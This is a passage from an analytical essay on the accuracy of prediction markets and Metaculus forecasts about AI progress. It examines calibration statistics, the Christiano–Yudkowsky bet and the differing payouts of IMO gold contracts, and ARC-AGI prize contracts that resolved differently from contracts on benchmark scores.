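No calibration study from 2025 or 2026 seems to cover AI markets alone, possibly because there is little to study. In a review for the magazine Asterisk (2026), a former chief technology officer of Metaculus counted dozens of AI markets on Kalshi and Polymarket, with $25 million in trading, on which labs would have the top models on certain dates. The reviewer judged them too poor in quality to help anyone make a decision. The review also found that more heavily traded markets were more accurate, but only among those that lasted 90 days or more.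 This suggests that AGI contracts may be less accurate, since they run for years and attract little money.

Manifold has far more AI markets because its users can create their own. *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?*, the August 2026 analysis that its author decided to withdraw, recorded each market's price three days after opening, halfway to resolution and three days before resolution. It excluded short-lived markets and those with fewer than three traders, which together made up about a third of the total. The 8-point excess in early prices shrank to about 6 points at the halfway reading and 1 point at the last.

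The analysis also broke its results down by topic. Its AI figures are worth examining despite the flawed filters, because such figures are hard to find elsewhere.

The topic figures are skill scores:

skill = 1 − Brier score / [*r*(1 − *r*)]

Here *r* is the share of the topic's markets that resolved Yes. A perfect set of forecasts has a skill of 1, and forecasting *r* for every market gives a skill of 0.

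| Manifold topic | Markets | Resolved Yes | Skill 3 days after opening | Skill halfway | Skill 3 days before resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 4,215 | 31.8% | 0.165 | 0.312 | 0.637 |
| OpenAI | 1,314 | 33.6% | 0.230 | 0.402 | 0.683 |
| Technical AI timelines | 962 | 36.8% | 0.156 | 0.295 | 0.631 |
| AI safety | 464 | 24.4% | 0.109 | 0.275 | 0.656 |
| US politics | 6,146 | 35.6% | 0.253 | 0.382 | 0.671 |
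| Sports | 3,412 | 41.3% | 0.169 | 0.287 | 0.517 |

Early AI prices had about as much skill as early sports prices and less than political ones. Their average Brier score was 0.181, a modest improvement on the 0.217 that forecasting 31.8% every time would have scored. Traders had a harder task than this comparison suggests, because they did not know in advance that 31.8% of the markets would resolve Yes. The skill score of 0.637 near the end is less impressive than it looks, because some outcomes were probably already obvious.

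Prices can be well calibrated and still have a low skill score. If it is hard to tell in advance which AI events will happen, well-calibrated prices will all be close to the base rate and skill will be close to zero. The analysis found roughly this pattern across all of Manifold for new markets that took about a year to resolve, whose early prices carried almost no information beyond the base rate. Sorting markets by how long they lasted can distort such comparisons, but the result is still a reason not to read much into the price of a new long-dated market.

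### The older record on Metaculus

Researchers have studied the AI record of Metaculus more closely, but their reviews date from 2021 to 2023. Most of the forecasts they examined concern the years before ChatGPT or the months just after its release, so the reviews do not measure how today's forecasters perform.

In 2023, a critic called Metaculus's performance on yes-or-no AI questions "near chance", based on a sample with an average Brier score of 0.237. Metaculus staff replied that the community had averaged 0.207 on all 64 of the site's resolved yes-or-no AI questions. They said this beats both the 0.25 from always forecasting 50% and the 0.33 that random probabilities score on average, and that even a perfectly calibrated forecaster does worse than 0.207 on questions whose true probability is between 30% and 70%.

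Still, a constant forecast of 50% is easy to beat. On the earlier set of 41 Metaculus questions, 11 resolved Yes, and forecasting 27% every time would have scored 0.196, slightly better than the community's 0.203. Nobody knew the 27% beforehand, so this does not show that the forecasters were incompetent. But they expected too many developments overall, and what they knew about individual questions was not enough to make up for it.

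The site produced a second forecast, the "Metaculus prediction", which gave more weight to people with good records and moved the result away from 50%. It scored 0.182 on the 64 questions. The improvement fits Le's finding that crowd forecasts are often too close to 50%, though the weighting could also explain it.

Metaculus also reviewed 88 AI questions with numerical answers. It in effect scored each forecast as a set of yes-or-no forecasts, one for every possible threshold ("will the value be at most *x*?"), and averaged the Brier scores. The community scored 0.096, and a forecast that treated every value in the allowed range as equally likely scored 0.172. Metaculus concluded that its users did better on numerical questions than on yes-or-no ones, where the community scored 0.207. The difference in scores is weak evidence for this, because many thresholds are far from any plausible answer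 and therefore easy to get right.

On numerical questions, moving forecasts further from the middle did not help. The Metaculus prediction scored 0.103, slightly worse than the plain community forecast. In the discussion below the review, Metaculus said the community had already been overconfident on the numerical AI questions where it did worst. Forecasts were also overconfident on an earlier set of 16 numerical AI questions, where the answer fell within the middle half of the forecast range only twice, instead of the expected eight or so times. The answer to Metaculus's AGI question is a date, which is also a number, so the forecast range of likely dates may be too narrow.

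Accuracy on AI questions also got worse further from resolution. The table gives the community's average Brier scores.

| When the forecast was read | AI questions | Score | All questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At resolution | 46 | 0.198 | 1,710 | 0.092 |
| 1 month before | 40 | 0.205 | 1,463 | 0.112 |
| 6 months before | 21 | 0.240 | 777 | 0.127 |
| 1 year before | 13 | 0.254 | 334 | 0.145 |

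A year ahead, the community scored 0.254 on 13 AI questions, slightly worse than someone who always said 50%. With so few questions, reversing the outcome of one forecast at 80% would change the average by 0.046, almost as much as the difference between 0.254 and 0.207. The rows also cover different questions, since only long-running ones can have a forecast from a year before. On the same 13 questions, the Metaculus prediction scored 0.107, better than its 0.128 at resolution. Forecasts should not get worse as the answer approaches, so the mix of questions must strongly affect the scores.

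### Benchmarks and other measures of progress

An average over all AI questions can also hide errors in opposite directions. In 2019, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy commissioned a Metaculus tournament on AI progress, with cash prizes. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) examined the 69 of the tournament's 111 questions that had clearly resolved by June 2023. The forecasts showed no overall bias. But AI systems did better on benchmarks than forecasters expected, while computing power and the number of research papers grew less than expected. Economic measures, such as the market value of technology companies, were also slightly lower than expected, but chance could explain the difference.

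Prieto was wary of concluding that AI had advanced faster than its effects on the world. Some of the other measures had little to do with AI progress. One concerned a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations. Counts of new papers over six months may depend on conference deadlines. Still, the split is a reason not to apply one correction to all AI prices. If the pattern persisted, prices would be too low for contracts on test scores and too high for contracts on wider effects. Kalshi's AGI contracts pay on company statements, which the tournament did not cover.

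The misses were often large. When forecasters expected too much, the result fell below the 10th percentile of their forecast more often than it fell between the 10th and 50th percentiles. With good calibration, it would fall between the 10th and 50th four times as often as below the 10th. Accuracy did not clearly worsen for longer-range forecasts, as those made about two years ahead did about as well as those made less than a year ahead.

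Prieto also fitted a version of the recalibration equation to 23 resolved yes-or-no questions from an earlier, smaller Metaculus set, answered by some of the site's best forecasters and by AI safety experts. The result is the nearest thing to a recalibration slope for AI. Converted to the form Le uses, the estimate is about 2.1, with a 95% interval from 1.0 to 6.9. A slope of 2.1 would turn a forecast of 20% into 5%. A slope of 1.0 would leave it at 20%, and a slope of 6.9 would reduce it to less than 0.01%.

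## Mathematics olympiad gold: one event, contracts that paid differently

All these scores treat a contract's payout as the correct answer. For one AI event, a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), some contracts resolved Yes and others resolved No.

The IMO is an annual contest for school students. Contestants get three problems in each of two four-and-a-half-hour sessions. Each problem is worth 7 points, so a perfect score is 42. In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that an AI system had scored 35, exactly that year's threshold for gold. By then, people had been trading on such a result for more than three years.

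### Two forecasts become a market

The longest-running of these markets came out of a debate between two AI researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wanted a measurable prediction they disagreed on. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave an 8% chance that an AI would reach gold at one of the contests from 2022 to 2025, and a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of them. Yudkowsky put the chance of gold at 16% or more.

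Christiano worked out in advance how much the result should count. Yudkowsky would gain one "bit" of credit if there was a gold, and Christiano would gain about an eighth of a bit if there wasn't. These are differences in base-2 logarithmic score: log₂(0.16/0.08) is 1, and log₂(0.92/0.84) is about 0.13. One bit would double Yudkowsky's weight relative to Christiano's for someone who had trusted them equally, though Christiano thought that was too large an adjustment for a question neither had studied closely.

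The two took their definition from the IMO Grand Challenge, a proposal to build an AI that wins gold. Its rules required the developers to release the AI as open source before the first day of the contest. Yudkowsky objected that this rule could make the answer No even if an AI was able to win gold, and he limited his forecast to whether an AI would have that ability. The same rule later mattered to people betting real money.

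A reader then opened a Manifold market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. It would resolve Yes if either Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledged that an AI had succeeded, so the outcome depended on their judgement.

Their judgement was open to argument because Christiano had written about an AI built before the contest, while Yudkowsky had written about the capability existing by the end of 2025. Early in 2025, traders disagreed about whether a new OpenAI model could settle the market by solving the 2024 problems if it had never seen them. One trader who argued that it could not bought 10,000 mana of No. Christiano commented on the market's page that only the 2025 contest would count.

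Christiano later posted detailed criteria. The AI had to finish within the students' time limits and submit one proof per problem. Its developers could not adjust it after seeing the problems, or make a hundred full attempts and report the best one. He would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible. If attempts on the 2025 problems had counted until the end of the year, he would have forecast about 10% instead of 8%.

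### The price from 2022 to the contest

Soon after the market opened, one trader thought the price of 58% was far too high and bet it down to 40%. The price then rose sharply to 69% in July 2024, when DeepMind announced that its systems had scored 28 out of 42 on that year's problems. That was a silver-medal score, though the systems had taken longer than the contest allows. The price climbed to about 85% by January 2025, after OpenAI announced o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers.

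The price was still around 82% in the spring, but a copy of the page from 12 July, days before the contest, shows 45%. On 19 July OpenAI announced its result, and the price jumped to 93%. According to a comment under Christiano's post, the market then resolved Yes, with Christiano's confirmation.

| When | Yes price | Brier score, given the Yes outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2022, before the large No bet | 58% | 0.18 |
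| Early 2022, after it | 40% | 0.36 |
| July 2024, after DeepMind's silver | 69% | 0.10 |
| January 2025, after o3 | 85% | 0.02 |
| Spring 2025 | 82% | 0.03 |
| 12 July 2025 | 45% | 0.30 |
| 19 July 2025, after OpenAI's announcement | 93% | 0.005 |

The market's Brier score (lower is better) was much better at every date than the 0.85 for Christiano's 8% forecast or the 0.71 for Yudkowsky's 16%. But a week before the result, the market scored worse than it had a year before, and worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%.

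Prices from stored web pages need checking, because a page's contents can be older than its save date. Another Manifold market, *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO)*, covered only the 2025 contest. A copy saved in September 2025, weeks after the market closed, shows a price of 52%. That copy lists 216 traders, while one from 9 July lists 318, so the September copy must show the market as it stood before 9 July, probably in late May.

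The 45% figure has better support. The narrower market stood at 44% on 1 July and 38% on 9 July. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* (2025) recalled that the main market was at about 40% just before the announcement.

Some copies of the main market's page also show that it resolved "N/A" on 9 December. This appears to refer to a separate sweepstakes version, which Manifold voided in December 2024. The play-money version was still trading in January 2025 and later resolved Yes.

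We can calculate how unusual this path was, although a single outcome cannot show whether a price was wrong. Suppose the price was right at every moment. Of 100 markets at 82%, 18 should end in No, and nearly all of those would fall through 45% first. Of the markets that fall to 45%, 55% should end in No. So about 33 of the 100 would fall that far (18 divided by 0.55), and about 15 of those would recover and pay Yes. The olympiad market's path would therefore be unremarkable, especially since people discuss this market partly because of its dramatic ending.

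### Why the price fell before the contest

Traders had reasonable grounds to sell. Researchers had tested leading language models on the 2025 US olympiad, which helps select the American team, and the models scored below 5%. In the comments on the narrower Manifold market, traders explained that developers had mostly trained these models on problems with short answers that a computer can easily check. IMO graders, however, mark complete proofs. A newer Gemini model scored about 25% soon afterwards, but by then the problems were public, and one trader distrusted the improvement.

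The other candidate was AlphaProof, which was part of DeepMind's 2024 entry and writes proofs in a formal language that a computer can verify. Traders noted that it was weak at combinatorics (problems about counting and arrangements), had needed days in 2024, and had been out of the news since. One trader bought No after an interview in which the mathematician Terence Tao seemed to imply that AI could not meet the time limit. A commenter suspected that Tao had inside information.

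After Christiano ruled that only the 2025 contest counted, the market's outcome also depended on a single exam. Each month without a public demonstration made success look less likely.

Traders appear to have been right about publicly available models. After the contest, the evaluation project MathArena tested such models on the 2025 problems, and none came close to gold. But the systems that reached gold were unreleased. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (Mowshowitz, 2025) quotes the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown as saying that OpenAI's result relied on recently developed techniques and surprised even many people at the company. Outside traders could therefore hardly have priced it in.

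The choice of problems also mattered. Before the contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* called medals "a fickle metric". The organizers set the gold threshold based on students' scores, and a problem that is hard for students can be easy for an AI. An AI can therefore win gold one year and miss it the next without any change in its ability.

Epoch AI argued in *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) that the five problems both systems solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and that the sixth was much harder than anything AI had managed. A commenter on LessWrong estimated from past contests that the third problem had only an 8% chance of being as easy as it was.

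One forecaster quoted in the same discussion gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold, almost entirely because the contest might contain few hard combinatorics problems. The contest did contain few, but OpenAI reached gold with a general language model. The forecaster would score well on a contract on whether an AI would win gold, despite having expected a different kind of system to do it.

Christiano's forecasts have the opposite problem. The 8% chance of gold looks bad, but Christiano also gave a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem, and neither lab solved it. Christiano explained in 2022 that a machine might win gold in a lucky year by solving the more mechanical problems, and was more confident that it wouldn't solve the hardest ones. The contract on gold therefore tested Christiano's less confident prediction.

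Both labs scored exactly 35, so losing one point each would have put them below the threshold. The market could then have resolved No on almost the same proofs from the same systems. That would have reversed the ranking of the Brier scores, with 0.67 for the spring price of 82% and 0.20 for the July price of 45%. The market's late fall would have looked like good forecasting, even though such a small change in score is almost no evidence about AI's mathematical ability.

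### Forecasts of the year

Metaculus had asked when an AI would win IMO gold, a question closer in form to the AGI questions. Mowshowitz quotes the median forecast as of each July.

| Forecast made in July | Median year | Years away, as forecast | Years away, in fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2043 | 22 | 4 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 7 | 3 |
| 2023 | 2028 | 5 | 2 |
| 2024 | 2026 | 2 | 1 |

Every year, the forecast wait was at least twice as long as the actual wait. The median also moved by 14 years between July 2021 and July 2022, so any one reading may not reflect settled opinion.

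These four rows concern one event, so they count as a single miss. A record of events that have already happened also leaves out any that forecasters expected by now but that haven't happened.

A similar Metaculus question about the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest, also resolved early. The community predicted 28 November 2025 (qumeric, 2022, *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad*), but the question resolved to 3 February 2025, almost ten months sooner. No olympiad was under way in February, so a result on past problems evidently counted. Christiano had refused to count such results for mathematics, and the same rule would have given the informatics question a later date.

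### The real-money contracts

Traders put about $1 million into Polymarket's contract on the same achievement, which the trading site Accrue listed as *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2025?*. It was a bet on whether any AI would get a gold medal at the IMO by the end of 2025. The two sources named for deciding the outcome were the IMO Grand Challenge, with its open-source condition, and the Artificial Intelligence Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) Prize, a separate competition for openly shared AI models.

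Neither OpenAI nor DeepMind had entered an open-source system. The contract last traded at 99.9 cents for No and 0.1 cents for Yes, so it almost certainly paid No. Anyone who bought Yes because they expected an AI to score 35 lost their money, even though an AI did reach that score.

Traders holding No could also argue, from a literal reading of Polymarket's first sentence, that no AI had received a medal. The IMO awards medals to students, and the labs had obtained gold-medal scores without entering as contestants. The IMO's president confirmed that DeepMind had earned "a gold medal score", and IMO coordinators graded its proofs. OpenAI had three former medallists grade its own. For Christiano, either result could count.

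Kalshi had a smaller contract, *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?*, with similar sources. It named the Grand Challenge committee and XTX Markets, the trading firm that funds the AIMO Prize. In about April 2025, it had drawn $88,019 and Yes cost 30 cents. If Kalshi applied the sources' own conditions, this contract should also have paid No.

That spring, a trader on the narrower Manifold market pointed out that real-money markets were near 30% while Manifold was near 70%. Another trader replied that the real-money markets were probably about an open-source AI.

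If the contracts had covered the same event, the gap would have been an obvious mistake, but no trader could have made a safe profit by closing it. Someone could have bought Yes for 30 cents on a real-money market and No for 30 in play money on Manifold. The winning contract would have paid 100 in its own currency, so a win on Manifold would not have covered the dollars lost on the other market. Prices on Manifold and Polymarket can therefore disagree for a long time even when the wording is identical.

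Because the contracts were worded differently, the two prices could both have been right. If the money contracts could pay only when an AI reached gold, prices of 70% and 30% would imply a 43% chance (30/70) that a gold result would satisfy the named sources.

The two prices did equally well when each is scored against its own contract's payout. A 70% forecast on a contract that paid Yes and a 30% forecast on one that paid No both have a Brier score of 0.09. But anyone who had read the money price as the chance of an AI reaching gold would have scored 0.49.

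The real-money price may still have been too high. Another small Manifold market, *An AI model published prior to the 2025 IMO achieves gold medal*, required only that the model be public or described in detail before the contest, which is easier to meet than full open-source release. It stood at 12% on 9 July, when the narrower market on any AI stood at 38%. That price is weak evidence because the market had nine traders, but it suggests that some buyers at 30 cents had either missed the open-source condition or expected the venue to overlook it.

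### A disputed No on Manifold

A clear definition can also lead to a dispute when a result falls near the threshold. *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) asked whether the public could use an AI to produce gold-level solutions once the problems were online. The market's creator resolved it No on 29 July, citing MathArena's tests.

A trader objected. Huang and Yang had reported gold-level results with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model the public could already use, in an early version of *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*. In their method, a model writes a proof, checks it for errors, and repeats the process. They later got the same result with other leading models.

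The creator replied that the researchers had given the model hints and generated many candidate solutions. The creator argued that people who can look up the answers can steer a model towards them without meaning to, and offered to pay Yes holders double their lost winnings if the same prompts and models reached gold or came close on the 2026 problems.

Both sides had a case. The rules were about what the public could do with the model, and Huang and Yang had obtained the proofs with a public model. But the creator had said months earlier that the purpose was to keep information about the solutions away from the AI. Neither the trader nor the creator disputed that Gemini had produced the proofs, but they disagreed about how much help was allowed, which the rules had not specified.

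Another Manifold market, *Will an AI get gold on this Olympiad*, listed several olympiads and had resolved Yes for mathematics by 22 July. The record therefore includes the results of the 2025 contest in at least four forms.

| Contract | What decided it | Earlier price | Payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold, main market | Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledging success | 82% in spring, 45% on 12 July | Yes |
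| Manifold, several olympiads | The creator's judgement that an AI had won gold | Not known | Yes |
| Manifold, publicly accessible AI | Gold from a model the public could use | Not known | No |
| Polymarket, 2025 | The IMO Grand Challenge or AIMO Prize | About 30% in spring, if a trader's remark about money markets is right | No, judging by its final trades |

An analyst who pooled these contracts would have two Yes outcomes and two No outcomes from one exam. The split adds little to the number of independent tests of whether traders can predict AI progress, because it mainly tests whether they had read the rules.

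Such splits also happen outside AI. Bloomberg's *Kalshi, Polymarket Diverge on Handling of Iran War Predictions* (2026) describes contracts on whether the rapper Cardi B would perform at the Super Bowl. Polymarket counted her dancing on stage as a performance, while Kalshi in effect gave refunds.

### Perfect scores and a falling price

Polymarket listed the question again for 2026 with the same two sources. The 2025 version had ended with No at 99.9 cents, which gave traders a clear precedent, but the new contract still traded well above 50 cents for months.

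| Date in 2026 | Yes price |
|---|---|
| 25 April | 78 cents |
| Mid-May | 61% and 71%, both on one page |
| June | 82 cents |
| 29 July | 57 cents |
| 23 August | 15% and 22%, both on one page |

Between the June and July prices, AI systems from Huawei and Xiaohongshu, the Chinese company behind the social network RedNote, achieved perfect scores on the six problems at the 2026 contest in Shanghai, as ABC Color's *IA alcanza puntaje perfecto en Olimpiada Internacional de Matemáticas* (2026) reported. Chen (2026), in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, compared this with the previous year's 35 points.

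The official status of the results had improved too. In *华为小艺AI以满分42分摘得IMO 2026金牌，AI智能体首次满分攻克国际数学奥赛*, 钟 (2026) reports that Huawei's system took part at the IMO's special invitation and calls the result a gold medal. Polymarket's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026?* notes that IMO graders verified both perfect scores.

Yet the price was lower a week later and had collapsed by late August. The commentary on Polymarket's page attributes this to the rules: the AI systems had not competed as registered contestants, and the IMO admits only school students under 20. The contract also required one of the two named sources to recognize a win.

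The earlier price of 82 cents deserves little weight. By June, 99 traders had put about $6,000 into the contract, and many of the latest trades were worth only a few dollars. In April, the market-tracking page *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026?*, from Orrery, had already warned that small orders could move the price and that the resolution was ambiguous. One account repeatedly bought No at 18 cents in June. By late August, No was worth about 80 cents, but the market had been too small for anyone who read the rules carefully to make much money.

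The contract runs through December 2026, so a late ruling could still make it pay Yes. If it pays No, the June price will have a Brier score of 0.67 and the August price of 15% will have a score of 0.02. A dataset would then record a large forecasting error in June, although a trader who thought AI was very likely to reach gold that summer would have been right.

### Separating the ability from the ruling

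The price of such a contract combines two judgements:

P(pays Yes) = P(ability) × P(Yes ruling, given the ability) + P(no ability) × P(Yes ruling, given no ability)

The last term is usually small, though the Myrnohrad map edit shows that it is not always zero. In spring 2025, the money markets' price of 30% could have come from 70% for the ability and 43% for the ruling, or from 35% for the ability and 86% for the ruling. Someone who saw only the price could not have told which pair traders had in mind.

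The 2026 contract is easier to interpret because the ability was no longer in doubt after 22 July. The price of 57 cents a week later and the prices of 15% to 22% in August reflected only traders' expectations about the ruling. Those expectations shifted by some 35 to 42 points in less than a month, even though the rules had not changed.

Premise 1 can therefore hold for a contract even if its price misleads people about the technology, and a price can also look wrong because the ruling was a surprise. For the AGI-date contracts, the IMO score corresponds to a system that can do what people do, and the ruling to a decision that a company's statement used the right words. The olympiad contracts were based on an exam with an agreed marking scheme, so everyone could see afterwards whether traders had misjudged the technology or the ruling. AGI has no such exam, so a wrong price may be much harder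 to diagnose.

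## ARC-AGI contracts: benchmark scores versus prize conditions

The olympiad contracts depended on both an AI's ability and somebody's ruling on it. Contracts on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles for testing AI, come closer to separating the two. Some pay if an AI reaches a certain score, while others pay only if somebody wins a cash prize whose conditions the strongest AI models cannot meet.

### The puzzles and the prize

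The AI researcher François Chollet introduced ARC-AGI in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which the same unstated rule turns one grid into the other. The solver gets two tries to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on the contest, people wrote every puzzle and gave each its own logic. The puzzles require no language or factual knowledge, only basic ideas that children usually have by age four, such as what counts as an object.

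ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025 with the same format but puzzles that are much harder for AI. ARC-AGI-3 followed in March 2026. It is a set of small games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. Its scoring penalizes wasted moves. According to The Decoder, if a good human player needs 10 moves for a level and the AI needs 100, the AI gets (10/100)², or 1%.

Since 2024, the ARC Prize Foundation has run a yearly contest on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions. In the first two years, the grand prize required a score of at least 85%. In *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell was not sure why the organizers chose that number, but linked it to a New York University study in which people averaged 84%.

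Under ARC Prize's 2025 rules, a winning entry had to score at least 85% on a hidden set of puzzles with about $50 of computing, and the team had to publish its code before seeing its final score. Entries also run without internet access, which excludes models such as GPT and Claude because they run on their companies' servers. *ARC-AGI-2*, the paper that introduced the benchmark's second version, reports that MindsAI had the highest score in the first contest, in 2024, with 55.5%, but was ineligible for the prize because it did not publish its solution. The top eligible entry scored 53.5%.

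ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) describes a second leaderboard, where the foundation tests commercial models and allows internet access and more computing power. This leaderboard uses different puzzles so that the contest's hidden set cannot leak. Commercial models therefore get no score on the hidden set that decides the prize, however capable they are.

### High scores without a prize

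On 20 December 2024, weeks after the first contest ended, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored between about 75% and 88% on the original puzzles, depending on how much computing it used. Nobody won the grand prize. o3 did not qualify because it was a closed model and its best score took far more computing than the contest allowed.

Commercial models were ahead of the prize entries again in the next two years.

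| Date | Version | Best commercial score | Best prize entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | About 88% | 53.5% |
| December 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | 54.2% | 24% |
| December 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | 100% with a special setup, 81.2% with the standard one | 72.6% |

The two columns come from different sets of puzzles, so the gaps are approximate. The 2025 commercial score is GPT-5.2 Pro's, as listed by IntuitionLabs. The 24% was the best result from 1,455 teams, according to ARC Prize, and cost 20 cents a puzzle.

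By late 2026, prize entrants had solved ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 4 December the foundation announced four scores above 85%. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, came first with 91.25%.

The $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3 is still unclaimed. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* requires an eligible entry to score 100% to win it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has reached that score but cannot enter, so a contract on the score would now resolve differently from a contract on the prize. The same could have happened after o3's result.

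### Prices and payouts

Full price histories are not available for most of these markets, so the table gives early, middle and late prices where they exist. For the prize contracts, it lists the outcome implied by the foundation's results.

| Contract | What had to happen | Early | Middle | Late | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold, prize in 2024 | A team wins the grand prize | Not known | Not known | 4% | No |
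| Manifold, prize by end of 2025 | 85% on the original version's hidden set | 49% (December 2024) | 20% (June 2025) | 7% (later in 2025) | No |
| Manifold, prize before January 2026 | The foundation awards any of the grand prize | 12% (June 2025) | 8% (September) | 9% (November) | No |
| Manifold, winning score in 2025 | The contest's winner scores at least 50% on ARC-AGI-2 | 30% | 16% | 6% | No |
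| Polymarket, by 3 November 2025 | Any team scores 85% on ARC-AGI-2's hidden set | Not known | About 5 cents | 0.1 cents | No, judging by its final trades |
| Manifold, prize before January 2027 | The foundation awards any of the grand prize | 35% (second half of 2025) | 46% (February 2026) | 45% (June 2026) | Yes |
| Manifold, score by 1 January 2025 | 85% on the original version, commercial models allowed, limited cost | Not known | Not known | Not known | No |

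The three Manifold contracts on 2025 and the Polymarket contract all depended on the same contest, so together they are close to a single test of whether traders could predict how well small, open systems would do that year.

### Prize prices for 2025 were too high

Manifold's *Will the ARC-AGI grand prize be claimed by end of 2025?* stood at 49% in a copy saved on 16 December 2024, four days before the o3 result. One trader had argued that success was likely because the puzzles seemed easy, companies were investing hundreds of billions of dollars in AI, and beating the benchmark brought prestige. These were reasons to expect a high score from somebody, and o3 soon achieved one. But another trader had already pointed out that the prize excluded closed models.

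The market's creator had also fixed the required score at 85% on the original puzzles, even if the foundation changed its requirements. The foundation then moved the 2025 contest to ARC-AGI-2, so no contest still offered a prize for the original version. Traders had discussed a possible switch beforehand, when the price was 49%. A market that appears to be the same one under a new title was at 20% the following June.

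A price of 49% gets a Brier score of 0.24 when the outcome is No, about the same as a coin flip. Better information about AI would not necessarily have helped. Someone who knew on 16 December exactly what o3 would score had a reason to buy Yes, but would have lost money by holding it, because the contract depended on the prize conditions.

Manifold's *ARC-AGI-2 prize winning score >=50% in 2025?* had a similar problem. It resolved No on 5 December 2025, when the best entry had 24%. According to IntuitionLabs, the foundation reported a score of 54% that same day for a system that the start-up Poetiq had built around Google's Gemini 3 Pro. A trader asked whether the market might reopen for GPT-5.2.

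Some traders did not at first understand what they were betting on. One bought No, then asked whether the market covered any lab's model under any conditions. When others brought up GPT-5, a trader asked what commercial models had to do with the market.

Confusion about eligibility probably does not explain the whole error. Manifold's *ARC-AGI-2 Top Score in 2025* split the possible winning scores into ranges, and at one point its expected score was 41.5%. Traders gave the correct range, 20% to 30%, a 23% chance and higher ranges about 73%. To the extent that they knew the rules, they overestimated what an open system could do with $50 of computing.

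The two markets' prices were also inconsistent. In the market on score ranges, the prices for ranges from 50% upwards added up to about 26%, while the contract on a winning score of at least 50% was priced at 16%. Both depended on the same winning score, so at least one price was wrong. With only 29 traders in the range market, nobody had closed the gap.

Polymarket's contract covered "any team" that reached 85% by 3 November 2025, according to the tracking site Struct. The score had to be on the private set, so the contract was in practice a bet on the contest rather than on the score alone. Traders put $135,000 into it, far more than into some of the AGI contracts, and Yes still traded at around 5 cents shortly before the price collapsed.

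Forecasters did better over a short horizon. In Metaculus' *What will be the highest score for the "ARC Prize 2025" competition* (2025), they predicted the top score on the contest's public leaderboard at the end of August. When forecasting closed a month earlier, the median of 124 forecasters was 24%. The eventual winner also scored 24%, but on the hidden set and after a later deadline, so this is only a rough check.

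### Score forecasts were too slow

Forecasts of the score itself erred in the opposite direction. The Metaculus question *By what year will an AI achieve at least 85%* had a median forecast of July 2026 but resolved to 20 December 2024, about 18 months earlier. Half of the forecast probability lay between June 2025 and March 2028, entirely after the resolution date. Only four people had made a forecast, so this is weak evidence about Metaculus.

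The Metaculus question *When will an AI system achieve a score of at least 85%* had 11 forecasters and a median of July 2025. If o3 also counted there, the median was about seven months too late. Both forecasts were too late, but neither is strong evidence of how well a large crowd would have done.

The same result did not count in every contract. Manifold's *By when will 85% be reached on the public evaluation set* allowed commercial models but limited costs to roughly $10,000. Its contract for 1 January 2025 resolved No, presumably because o3 had passed 85% only with a much larger budget. Traders then gave a 91% chance of success by the start of 2026, and 82% on a later copy of the market. They seem to have thought the remaining problem was cost.

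A score contract therefore has its own conditions, and they matter more with ARC-AGI-3. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that makes a model write each game's rules as a program, test them and plan its moves. Claude models using this software reached 99% on the public games in July 2026. The highest score the foundation had verified by then was 7.78%, on unpublished games and with its own setup. A contract on "90% by August" could have resolved yes or no, depending on which games and setup its rules allowed.

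Verified scores soon rose as well. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% on 3 September with the standard setup. By December, Claude Fable 5.2 led on that setup with 81.2%. GPT-6.2 Astra achieved a perfect score with software that carried its reasoning from one move to the next, but scored 70.3% without it. Faisal notes that the surrounding software can change the result as much as the model does.

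### The 2026 prize contract was too low

People were already trading Manifold's *Will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed before January 2027?* when the foundation changed the prize. The contract required the foundation to award some of the grand prize for a score of at least 85%. If the foundation changed that threshold, a binding commitment to pay a prize with the same name would be enough.

For 2026, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* offered a $275,000 grand prize to the team with the best written account of its solution. The grand prize no longer required a particular score, but reaching 85% earned a separate $150,000 bonus. An earlier ARC Prize draft would have given the grand prize to the team with the top score, however low.

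On a literal reading, this change made Yes very likely even if no system came near 85%. Yes was still not certain, because ARC Prize's general rules let the foundation decide how many prizes to award, and a trader could have argued that its commitment was not binding. But the price was still 45% in June, even though the contest had been open since March.

An automated account that bet on No in the spring put the chance of Yes at about 12%. The best prize entry had scored 24%, and the account judged the 61-point gap to the 85% threshold too large to close in eight months. It also took the launch of ARC-AGI-3 as a sign that the foundation expected the ARC-AGI-2 prize to go unclaimed. The account was wrong about capability, since four teams closed the gap. It also seems to have missed that the grand prize no longer depended on closing it.

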